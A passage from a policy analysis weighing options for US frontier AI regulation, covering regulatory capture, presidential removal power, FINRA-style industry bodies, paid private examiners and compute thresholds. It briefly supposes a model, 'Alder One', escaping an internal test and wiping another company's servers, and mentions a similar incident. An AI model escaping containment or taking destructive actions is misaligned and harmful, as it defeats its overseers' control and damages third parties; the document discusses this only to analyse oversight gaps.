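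The cost to start-ups is an objection to licensing, whichever agency issues the license. A start-up would face the same costs if the FDA licensed frontier models, and few if a new agency only kept a register. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* accepts government oversight of AI but considers licensing insufficient, especially if it covers only the most capable models.

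### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. Industries seek regulation because a government can do things that companies cannot do for themselves, including paying them subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices.

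Politicians supply these favors because they need votes and money. An industry has few companies, each with a lot at stake, so they can organize and pay. Members of the public each lose only a little. They also vote for a candidate's whole program, so they can't easily punish one bad rule.

Suppose a testing rule keeps new developers out of the market, and Alder and two rivals each earn an extra $100 million a year. Their 100 million customers each pay $4 more a year, or $400 million in all, which is $100 million more than the companies gain. No customer would hire a lobbyist to save $4, but each company could spend tens of millions of dollars a year defending the rule and still profit from it.

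Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their freight. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where railroads carried goods over distances too long for trucks to compete. He also noted that the board that controlled American airline routes had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

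Kapoor and Narayanan describe the lobbying for AI licenses in 2023 as a case of capture. Industry support is weak evidence of this, though. Companies that want more time for testing but would fall behind if they waited alone would ask for a binding rule even if it did nothing to keep out competitors. Also, many of Alder's customers are banks, hospitals and software firms that have far more than $4 at stake and can hire lobbyists too. A regulator's dependence on the industry for staff may be the greater danger. There are only about five frontier labs, so many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for one of them or hope to.

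Opponents of a new agency often assume that scattered authority is harder to capture. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency overseeing a single industry hears mostly from that industry, while one overseeing many hears from companies with opposing interests. By this reasoning, the FTC and the courts would be harder to capture than an AI agency. Many sector regulators also oversee a single industry, but not the AI industry. If carmakers had captured the road safety regulator, for example, it would probably try to blame Alder for crashes, so Alder would gain little.

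Scattered authority is more vulnerable to capture when companies can choose their regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, an American lender could change regulators by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and Congress abolished it after the crisis. Existing agencies therefore resist capture best when each has a field that companies cannot leave. Even then, a risk that falls outside every agency's field goes unregulated.

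### Control over technology and speech

An official who can approve or refuse a general-purpose model has influence over everything people do with it, including what they read and write. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill's Department of Artificial Intelligence part of an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech.

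The official could censor a model's answers informally. Suppose a regulator reviewing Alder One mentions that its answers about immigration seem unfair to the president. A 90-day delay would hold up about $490 million of Alder's revenue, and retraining the model to answer differently might cost $1 million. Alder would probably retrain it and never complain, and courts would have no order to review.

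Existing agencies can use approval powers in this way too. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns the television network CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to receive complaints of bias. Critics on the right and the left also say the current administration controls the release of AI models through undisclosed standards, without any AI agency. This criticism appears in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

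A statute could reduce the danger by limiting the regulator to catastrophic risks such as epidemics and cyberattacks, forbidding it to consider a model's political views, and requiring it to publish its reasons. The Constitution also offers some protection. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but does not rule out licensing. The paper also finds that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Alder would need to know, for instance, whether it could demand a hearing when officials refused a first license, or only when they revoked one. These protections don't help if Alder prefers to give in quietly, so opponents have good reason to worry about who can put pressure on the regulator.

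### The president's power to fire commissioners

Congress traditionally dealt with that worry by giving a regulator several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could fire only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). On June 29, 2026, it overruled that decision by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

President Trump fired two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues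 them in federal court, and the Court considered each of these an executive power.

A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly exercise executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says Congress likely can no longer protect members of commissions with executive power from removal. Even if members of the independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 had fixed terms, the president could therefore dismiss them over a single unwelcome decision. Congress might still be able to protect members of a commission that only gave advice, like the one Calo proposed in 2014, because the Supreme Court left room for such protection at bodies with no executive power.

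The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld an injunction that keeps Lisa Cook on the Fed's board while her lawsuit continues. The vote was 5 to 4, according to Ballotpedia. The Court relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. An agency created in 2027 to examine AI models would have a hard time claiming a similar tradition.

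This ruling weakens the case for an independent AI commission, but it isn't a reason to prefer existing agencies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump’s power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Trump has also fired Democratic members of agencies that protect people from job discrimination and unsafe products. Dividing authority over AI among a dozen federal agencies offers less protection than it once did, because the president can remove the heads of all of them. Judges remain independent, and the ruling does not give the president power over state regulators such as New York's AI office.

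Congress still has other ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, requiring more than a simple majority, and refusing to confirm nominees. The effect would depend on what happens when a commission cannot decide. For example, an AI commission might have five members, no more than three from one party, and need four votes to act. If the president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not act. Under a licensing law, Alder One would stay off the market unless the law approved models automatically after a deadline. If the commission had only an emergency power to halt models, Alder One would stay on sale however dangerous it was.

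In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from these agencies, because a president would likely veto the bill. This is a reason for caution before creating a strong AI regulator, since Congress could find the law very hard to repeal if it disliked how a president used the agency.

### Less deference to agencies

The Court also ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For 40 years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. They now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they still respect a choice that Congress has left to the agency.

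Suppose a law covers models "trained with" more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a regulator counts the computation Alder used to produce synthetic training data toward that threshold. Before 2024, a court would have upheld the regulator's interpretation if it was reasonable. Now Alder wins if the judge thinks another interpretation is better. Congress can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the law that the regulator may decide how to count computation.

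*Loper Bright* may be a bigger problem for relying on existing agencies than for creating a new one. A new regulator would have a statute about frontier models, while existing agencies have to apply laws that Congress wrote for cars, drugs or unfair trade, and judges will no longer defer to their readings of ambiguous laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court also required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. Thierer himself objected when President Biden based AI reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production. Opponents of a new agency therefore cannot easily ask existing agencies to stretch their powers to cover new risks.

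### Three cases under existing US law

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued in *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth* that many existing laws apply to AI, and asked Congress to assess them before adding more. Three hypothetical cases show what these laws cover.

| Case | Who can act beforehand | Who can act afterward |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's lending model turns down qualified Black applicants | Bank examiners, who can inspect the model and the loan records | The CFPB or the bank's other regulators, the Justice Department, state attorneys general, rejected applicants |
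| An AI tool that reads brain scans misses strokes | The FDA, which reviews the tool before it goes on sale | The FDA, which can order a recall; injured patients |
| Alder One escapes from an internal test and wipes another company's servers | No federal regulator with specific authority | Prosecutors, if someone acted with criminal intent; the other company |

A bank that uses AI to make lending decisions must still follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in lending. It must also give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if a complicated model made the choice. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that its automated system put Black and Hispanic applicants at risk of unfair treatment. But most biased models don't use race directly and instead rely on facts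 correlated with it, such as the college an applicant attended. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop applying the Act to practices that have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. The main weakness here is the government's will to enforce the law, and a new agency under the same president would probably have the same priorities.

The FDA's powers over the scan reader are much stronger. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused. But the FDA's quality rules apply to the maker of the finished device, not to Alder. If an update to Alder One makes the scan reader miss strokes, the FDA must work through the manufacturer, and the regulators of banks and cars that use the same model may never hear about the fault. The FDA's authority also depends on a product's intended use. A doctor could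 paste the same scan into Alder One, which Alder sells as a general assistant and not for diagnosis, and the FDA might have no clear authority over the result. A central office that collected reports of faults in general-purpose models would help, even if it had no power to issue licenses. Stanford HAI favors such reports, along with audits, because the government can learn about risks from them without hiring many more staff.

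Existing law is weakest in the third case. The main federal law against hacking generally requires intent, and Alder did not intend to enter anyone's servers. The other company could sue for negligence, but many courts limit claims for purely financial losses when the companies have no contract with each other. California's law did not cover the similar OpenAI incident in July 2026. The FTC could perhaps investigate if consumers were harmed. None of these bodies has a duty to check before the test whether Alder's containment is good enough. The White House also lacks specific legal authority to stop Alder from releasing the model afterward, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

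So existing law deals fairly well with harm from AI products in regulated industries and badly with harm from a model that is not yet a product. That does not prove that Congress needs to create a new agency. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, and Congress could give CAISI the right to inspect internal tests. Opponents of a new agency can accept either change, but they can no longer say that existing law is enough.

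### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain chose the use-based approach in its March 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it expected one to cause confusion and conflict with existing bodies. Instead, the regulators of medicine, finance, communications and data protection would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. The principles had no legal force of their own. A central government team would watch for risks that no regulator covered. In February 2024, ministers announced £10 million to improve the regulators' knowledge of AI.

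In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, found large gaps in the country's oversight of AI. No regulator fully covers recruitment, for example, and oversight of education and policing is uneven. Frontier models were another gap, and in November 2023 the government created the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to test them. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. Britain had this central body of AI experts within eight months of rejecting a central AI regulator. The institute is much like the Center of Competence that Montgomery wanted for the United States.

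The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models but has not passed them. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Existing regulators therefore still supervise AI in Britain. If a British developer's model escaped from a test, no regulator would have had the specific job of inspecting that test beforehand.

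## The case for an industry-funded body or private verifiers under government supervision

Many people who want outsiders to examine frontier models before release don't want civil servants to do the work, mainly because of pay. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the yearly cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, far more than the government pays its own experts. In the earlier workload example, a regulator needed about 26 specialists to review 20 model versions a year. At $1 million each, they would cost $26 million a year, or about $5 million for each of five frontier labs, which is a quarter of 1% of Alder's revenue. A private body can also replace a test as soon as models outgrow it, whereas a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, wait for comments and answer them.

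Thomas concedes that Congress could give a public regulator the same advantages by lifting the pay cap, funding the regulator through a levy on the industry and exempting it from the usual timetable for making rules. Congress already lets the SEC and the banking regulators pay more than most agencies, though nowhere near $1 million. Thomas's case for a private body therefore depends on his prediction that Congress won't go further. He bases that prediction on the fact that Congress has never given a direct regulator all these features but has repeatedly given them to private bodies under government supervision, in finance, electricity and horse racing.

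The two main designs are a single industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and a market of competing examiners licensed by the government.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit that polices American brokerage firms. It has about 3,200 member firms, with 630,000 people registered to work for them, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Brokers have little choice about joining, because Congress has generally required them to belong to a self-regulatory organization since 1983, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner by the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer.

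FINRA's members pay fees that depend on their revenue, their trading volume and the number of people they register. FINRA writes rules for its members, but the SEC supervises the process and can add to the rules or delete them. FINRA must also file any new fee with the SEC. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

If FINRA suspects that a broker has cheated a customer, its staff investigate and can bring a disciplinary case. People from other brokerage firms sometimes help to decide these cases. The penalty can be a fine, a suspension or a permanent ban from the industry. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations, about three for every ten member firms, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern. It barred 187 people, expelled one firm and referred 1,729 cases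 to the SEC and other authorities. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million.

This takes a large organization. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1.22 billion, plus $140 million for technology and other projects. Markets Media's *FINRA Issues 2018 Budget Summary* reported that FINRA planned to have about 3,586 staff that year. FINRA says its staff grew moderately between 2021 and 2025 and then shrank after a voluntary buyout.

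FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", as a warning to investors, but labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, used public records of complaints, regulatory actions and brokers' past employers to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully.

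FINRA's board also approved $150 million in rebates to members for 2024 and 2025, about twice the fines FINRA imposed in 2025. The rebates show that members benefit when their regulator spends less. They don't prove leniency, because FINRA aims to break even and had collected more in fees than expected.

An AI body would have a harder time staying independent than FINRA, because each of five frontier labs might provide a fifth of its budget, while no single brokerage provides much of FINRA's income. Hoefer, who supports the idea, thinks having so few members would make capture a particular danger. He would keep the members from deciding which companies the rules cover, and end the arrangement after five years unless Congress renewed it.

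### The plans of June and July 2026

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. On July 14, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* under his own name, asking the United States to set up a standards body "much like" FINRA.

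Three days later, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The sources said the plan would give AI companies more certainty after the government had improvised limits on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and would reassure Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks.

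| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Treasury plan, as reported in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Independent directors and industry representatives | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | An independent regulator, with AI and financial firms helping to set standards |
| Federal supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | Not named | The SEC |
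| Who pays | The industry | Mostly the industry | Unclear |
| What it checks | At first, whether developers follow their own safety frameworks; later, technical standards | Hacking and biological abilities, deception, attempts to bypass safeguards | Unclear |
| Timing | Yearly audits, and a statement from the developer before each major release | Up to 30 days before release | Unclear |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Any company that has developed a frontier model becomes a member | Voluntary at first, then compulsory for sale in the US | Unclear |

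Under Hassabis's plan, Alder would send Alder One to the standards body up to 30 days before release. A 30-day wait would delay about $164 million of Alder's revenue. The body would test the model, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write some that developers had never seen, so that they couldn't train a model to pass them. Alder could ignore a bad result while the scheme was voluntary, but once it became compulsory, a model that failed could not be sold in the United States, which amounts to licensing even though the examiner is private.

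David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has generally opposed anything that resembles licensing, but Kahn reports that he preferred Hassabis's plan to direct government regulation. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from the first day.

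Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that a voluntary system needs a precise plan for becoming mandatory. The 30-day window also opens too late to prevent accidents in internal tests, such as the one at OpenAI in July. Thomas would require models to pass safety tests before developers used them internally, and would have the body's staff audit training.

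Hassabis's body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough. That would help Alder and its rival in the earlier example, neither of which would wait unless the other did. But competitors who agree to slow down risk an antitrust suit, so Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety.

Demis Hassabis said he hoped to have the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). When Bloomberg reported the Treasury plan, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it and President Trump had not yet seen it. On September 3, Hoefer described it as reportedly still under consideration. Two weeks later, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the body would report to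 a Treasury official, and did not mention the SEC. He also quoted a post in which Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Congress had passed no law creating either body by early December, so any version that met Hassabis's deadline would have to be voluntary. Thomas suggests the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would protect them from antitrust liability. September's White House accord relies instead on auditors the companies hire.

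### How private the body could stay

Under the Constitution, courts generally let Congress give private bodies a role in regulating an industry only if public officials keep the final say. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, a Cato Institute article (Frazier 2026), shows how this requirement changed the regulation of brokers. Under a 1934 law, stock exchanges mostly governed themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC authority over many more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions.

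The courts have since added limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA likely could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its procedures, and Hoefer notes that a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026. An AI body could revise a test in a week, but a federal official would probably have to review any decision that seriously harmed Alder, such as keeping Alder One off the market, before it took effect. Frazier concludes that supervision strict enough to satisfy the courts brings back many of the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

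Supervision also gives the president influence, because *Trump v. Slaughter* allows the president to fire the leaders of almost any supervising agency. Thomas would protect the private body by giving its board members staggered terms of more than four years and letting only the board remove them. The supervisor could still reject or rewrite the body's rules, so he would limit the subjects on which it could change them, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. These protections would help if a president wanted to punish one developer, but they would help less if a president wanted weak rules for everybody, because the supervisor could refuse to approve strict ones.

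Gadinis prefers a body with less power, modeled on accounting. In 1973 the accounting profession set up an international committee to write standards. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's work until it became more independent, and in 2001 a board of full-time members who had given up their ties to accounting firms replaced it. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. A similar board for AI could write a standard, and outside auditors could check whether Alder had followed it. A president would have little control over the board, but it could not stop Alder from releasing a model that failed.

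### Competing verifiers

The second design comes from "regulatory markets", a scheme of licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2019. The government would set the required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and each private regulator would develop its own methods of achieving them. A regulator that found a faster or more accurate test could win business from the others, while a government agency with no competitors might keep using an old one.

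The nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of this design, and the July FRONTIER Act would apply it through private examiners, called IVOs, that the new Under Secretary of Commerce would license. Only the largest developers would need an IVO, so Alder would have only its yearly auditor. *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill, including from Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, who wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes".

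Private examiners already do some of this work. Gadinis reports that METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models at four labs. But the company usually decides whether to let examiners in. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access one release at a time and make examiners sign nondisclosure agreements. A law that required verification could guarantee access.

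Frazier, who also favors several examiners, would separate them by subject. A private body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. The private bodies would run the tests, but a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to fine a developer or block a model. Under this plan Alder couldn't avoid a strict biological examination by choosing a lenient examiner for hacking. But a model that escapes from an internal test doesn't clearly belong to either subject, so Congress would have to decide who covers that risk.

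One objection is that developers would hire whichever examiner was easiest to satisfy. A reader of the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional asked why competing certifiers wouldn't quickly enter "a race to the bottom". Supporters answer that the government would license the examiners, set minimum requirements and compare their results. The revised FRONTIER Act weakens that answer because it gives the examiners no binding federal safety standards to apply. Gadinis says California has the same gap because it registered AI inspectors in September without a written standard for them to inspect against.

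### Credit ratings and electrical testing

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, are the usual example of how private verifiers can fail. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. Then the agencies began to charge the companies and banks that issued the bonds, which could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to thousands of investments built from risky home loans. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated highest in 2006 were later downgraded. The SEC had recognized the leading agencies since 1975, so government approval alone does not keep a verifier strict.

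Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has done much better with a similar source of income. It began in Chicago in 1894, when insurers backed William Merrill, an engineer who tested whether electrical products would start fires. Insurers lost money if an approved product burned down a building, so they wanted demanding tests. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, and they can choose a competing laboratory. For many kinds of workplace equipment, federal rules require approval from a laboratory that the Labor Department recognizes and audits. UL sends inspectors to factories without warning to check that the products being sold still match the ones it tested.

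UL and the rating agencies got different results partly because they had different customers and their errors came to light differently. UL has thousands of customers and can afford to lose one. A faulty heater causes a fire within months or years, and investigators can often trace it. The rating agencies depended on a few large banks for much of their mortgage business, and many of their errors stayed hidden until house prices fell and the bonds failed together. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market, because an examiner would have about five major customers and a model that could help start an epidemic might cause no visible harm for years. Testing a model for common faults, such as leaking customers' data, would be closer to UL's work.

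### An examiner paid by the firm it examines

Suppose a private examiner called Birch makes a profit of $2 million a year from Alder and expects to keep the contract for five years, so the contract is worth $10 million. Birch finds that Alder One gives amateurs some help with two of the twelve steps toward a biological weapon, and has to decide whether that is a failure. If it fails the model, there is an even chance that Alder will hire another examiner, an expected loss of $5 million. If it passes a model that it should have failed, there is perhaps a 1-in-100 chance of a scandal that destroys Birch's $50 million business, an expected loss of $500,000.

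A wrong pass therefore costs Birch a tenth as much as a fail. Because the result is ambiguous, this difference matters even if nobody at Birch is corrupt. Different rules would change both costs.

| Rule | Expected cost to Birch of failing Alder One | Expected cost to Birch of wrongly passing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alder chooses and pays Birch | $5 million | $500,000 |
| A common fund pays, but Alder still chooses | $5 million | $500,000 |
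| The regulator assigns Birch | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Birch must insure against $500 million of liability | $5 million | Up to $5.5 million |
| The regulator repeats one in five examinations | $5 million | About $10 million |

Pooling the fees makes no difference while Alder can still choose the examiner, because the examiner it chooses still gets the money. Pooling matters more for a single body like FINRA, where no company can take its fees elsewhere. Thomas would collect a levy from the companies that rent out computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. At a rate of 0.1%, a training run that cost $139 million would contribute $139,000, whatever the body thought of the resulting model. Nguyen and colleagues would have only neutral funders pay for the most sensitive task, defining what counts as safe, while the labs would pay for shared testing equipment.

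If examiners are assigned, Birch needn't fear losing Alder as a client, as long as Birch can't also sell Alder consulting or other services. But Birch would then have reason to fail every doubtful model, because a wrong pass could ruin it and a fail would do it no harm. The regulator would therefore also have to penalize unjustified fails. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a similar system, in which a board would assign credit-rating agencies to many bond issuers. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice.

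Liability is closest to Karnow's solution, in which the registry paid for damage by any program it had certified. If the 1-in-100 scandal involves $1 billion of harm and Birch is liable for half, the expected payment is $5 million, enough to make a wrong pass slightly more expensive for Birch than a fail. But Birch is worth only $50 million, which it would lose in the scandal anyway, so liability adds no deterrent unless the law requires Birch to carry insurance. The insurer would then have to tell strict examiners from lax ones and charge them different premiums, and insurers already struggle to judge frontier models.

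Having officials repeat some examinations works even if Alder chooses and pays the examiner. If officials recheck one in five and revoke the license of any examiner that wrongly passed a model, the expected cost of a wrong pass is 20% of $50 million, or $10 million. If officials detect only half of the wrong passes they recheck, the expected cost falls to about $5 million, and Birch has no financial reason to prefer either answer.

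An experiment with pollution auditors supports several of these changes. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

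The experiment changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Chimneys are also easier to check than models, because a second inspector can measure the same smoke, while two competent examiners could test Alder One and disagree about how much it helps an amateur. Rechecking one in five of the 20 yearly reviews would take about five government specialists instead of 26. The government would have to recruit specialists at least as skilled as the people at Birch, on the same salaries that led supporters to propose private examiners.

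## Whether a regulator can identify the systems it covers and test them

Keeping a register, issuing licenses and rechecking private examinations all require a rule for what counts as one system. A government that approves or rejects systems also needs tests reliable enough to justify its decisions. In 2024 the Stanford-led paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* questioned whether regulators could meet either condition. It predicted a flood of filings, developers designing systems to avoid the rules, a lack of agreed standards and too few technical staff.

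### Which of the 2024 objections still hold

Guha and colleagues worried that even a small fraction of the more than 120,000 models then hosted on Hugging Face could overwhelm an office. A compute threshold removes most of this problem. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the research group Epoch AI that runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, which is probably an undercount. One office could easily keep files on 148 models. Reviewing them at the rate in the earlier workload example, with ten specialists spending six weeks on each model, would occupy about 48 people for four years.

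Compliance remains a problem. Federal law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a public database, yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample broke the rules. Fines could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them. The US government also struggled to list its own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published an inventory, and the customs service at first did not count its facial scanning as AI. A frontier registry would be easier to enforce, because officials would notice a missing entry from one of five large labs much sooner than one from a hospital running a small trial.

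The objection about evasion is still as strong as it was. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell just under the limit. A developer could similarly plan a training run just below a compute threshold, or adjust a model so that it scores too low on a test to trigger a duty.

Testing standards are unsettled, partly because a general-purpose model has no typical use for a test to imitate. Developers also update their models often, so a licensing law would have to say which updates need a new application. The FDA has begun to let medical device makers describe some future updates in advance, so that the first approval covers them. That works better for a device with one purpose than for a general-purpose model like Alder One.

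The objection about staff has weakened since an early draft of the paper said that no US agency was well placed or funded to audit AI. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have now tested models from the leading labs, and the British institute had evaluated more than 30 by the end of 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the British institute found that novices with access to AI models were nearly five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write workable protocols for a difficult step in virus research. This is evidence against the draft's suggestion that language models might add little to what a would-be bioterrorist could find on Wikipedia.

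### How efficiency gains undermine a compute threshold

Of the six operations per parameter per token in the rule, about two are for the model's prediction and four are for the correction that follows. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 20% above a 10²⁶ threshold.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the main reasons for using this number. Among models of a given type, those that took more computation are generally more capable. Companies can measure computation fairly easily, and a high threshold spares small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls thresholds the best available tool for limiting the burden of regulation.

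Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to the model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until an equally capable model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP | Computation needed after a year |
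|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 96 days | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 times | 29 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50 times | 17 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could train an equally capable model below the threshold within about three months. At the middle rate and the chip prices used earlier, the cost of training such a model would fall from about $167 million to $17 million in a year.

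These estimates are rough. Few developers disclose how much computation they used, and some studies fit a trend to only a handful of models. One such fit produced an estimated gain of 30,000 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, cites an estimate of two to six times, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure might be 60. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the historical gain came from two changes in how developers build and train models, and that the gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. Newcomers with little computing power may therefore benefit less than the averages suggest. But according to *The Closing Window* (2026), if the trend continues, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters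 of chips.

At the same time, the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A threshold that matched the frontier today would be at 1/125 of it in three years. A regulator would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep covering only the most advanced models, but lower it about tenfold a year to keep covering models above a fixed level of danger. Legislators have to choose between these aims. The July FRONTIER Act allows only the first, because officials can raise its threshold but not lower it.

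### What counts as training

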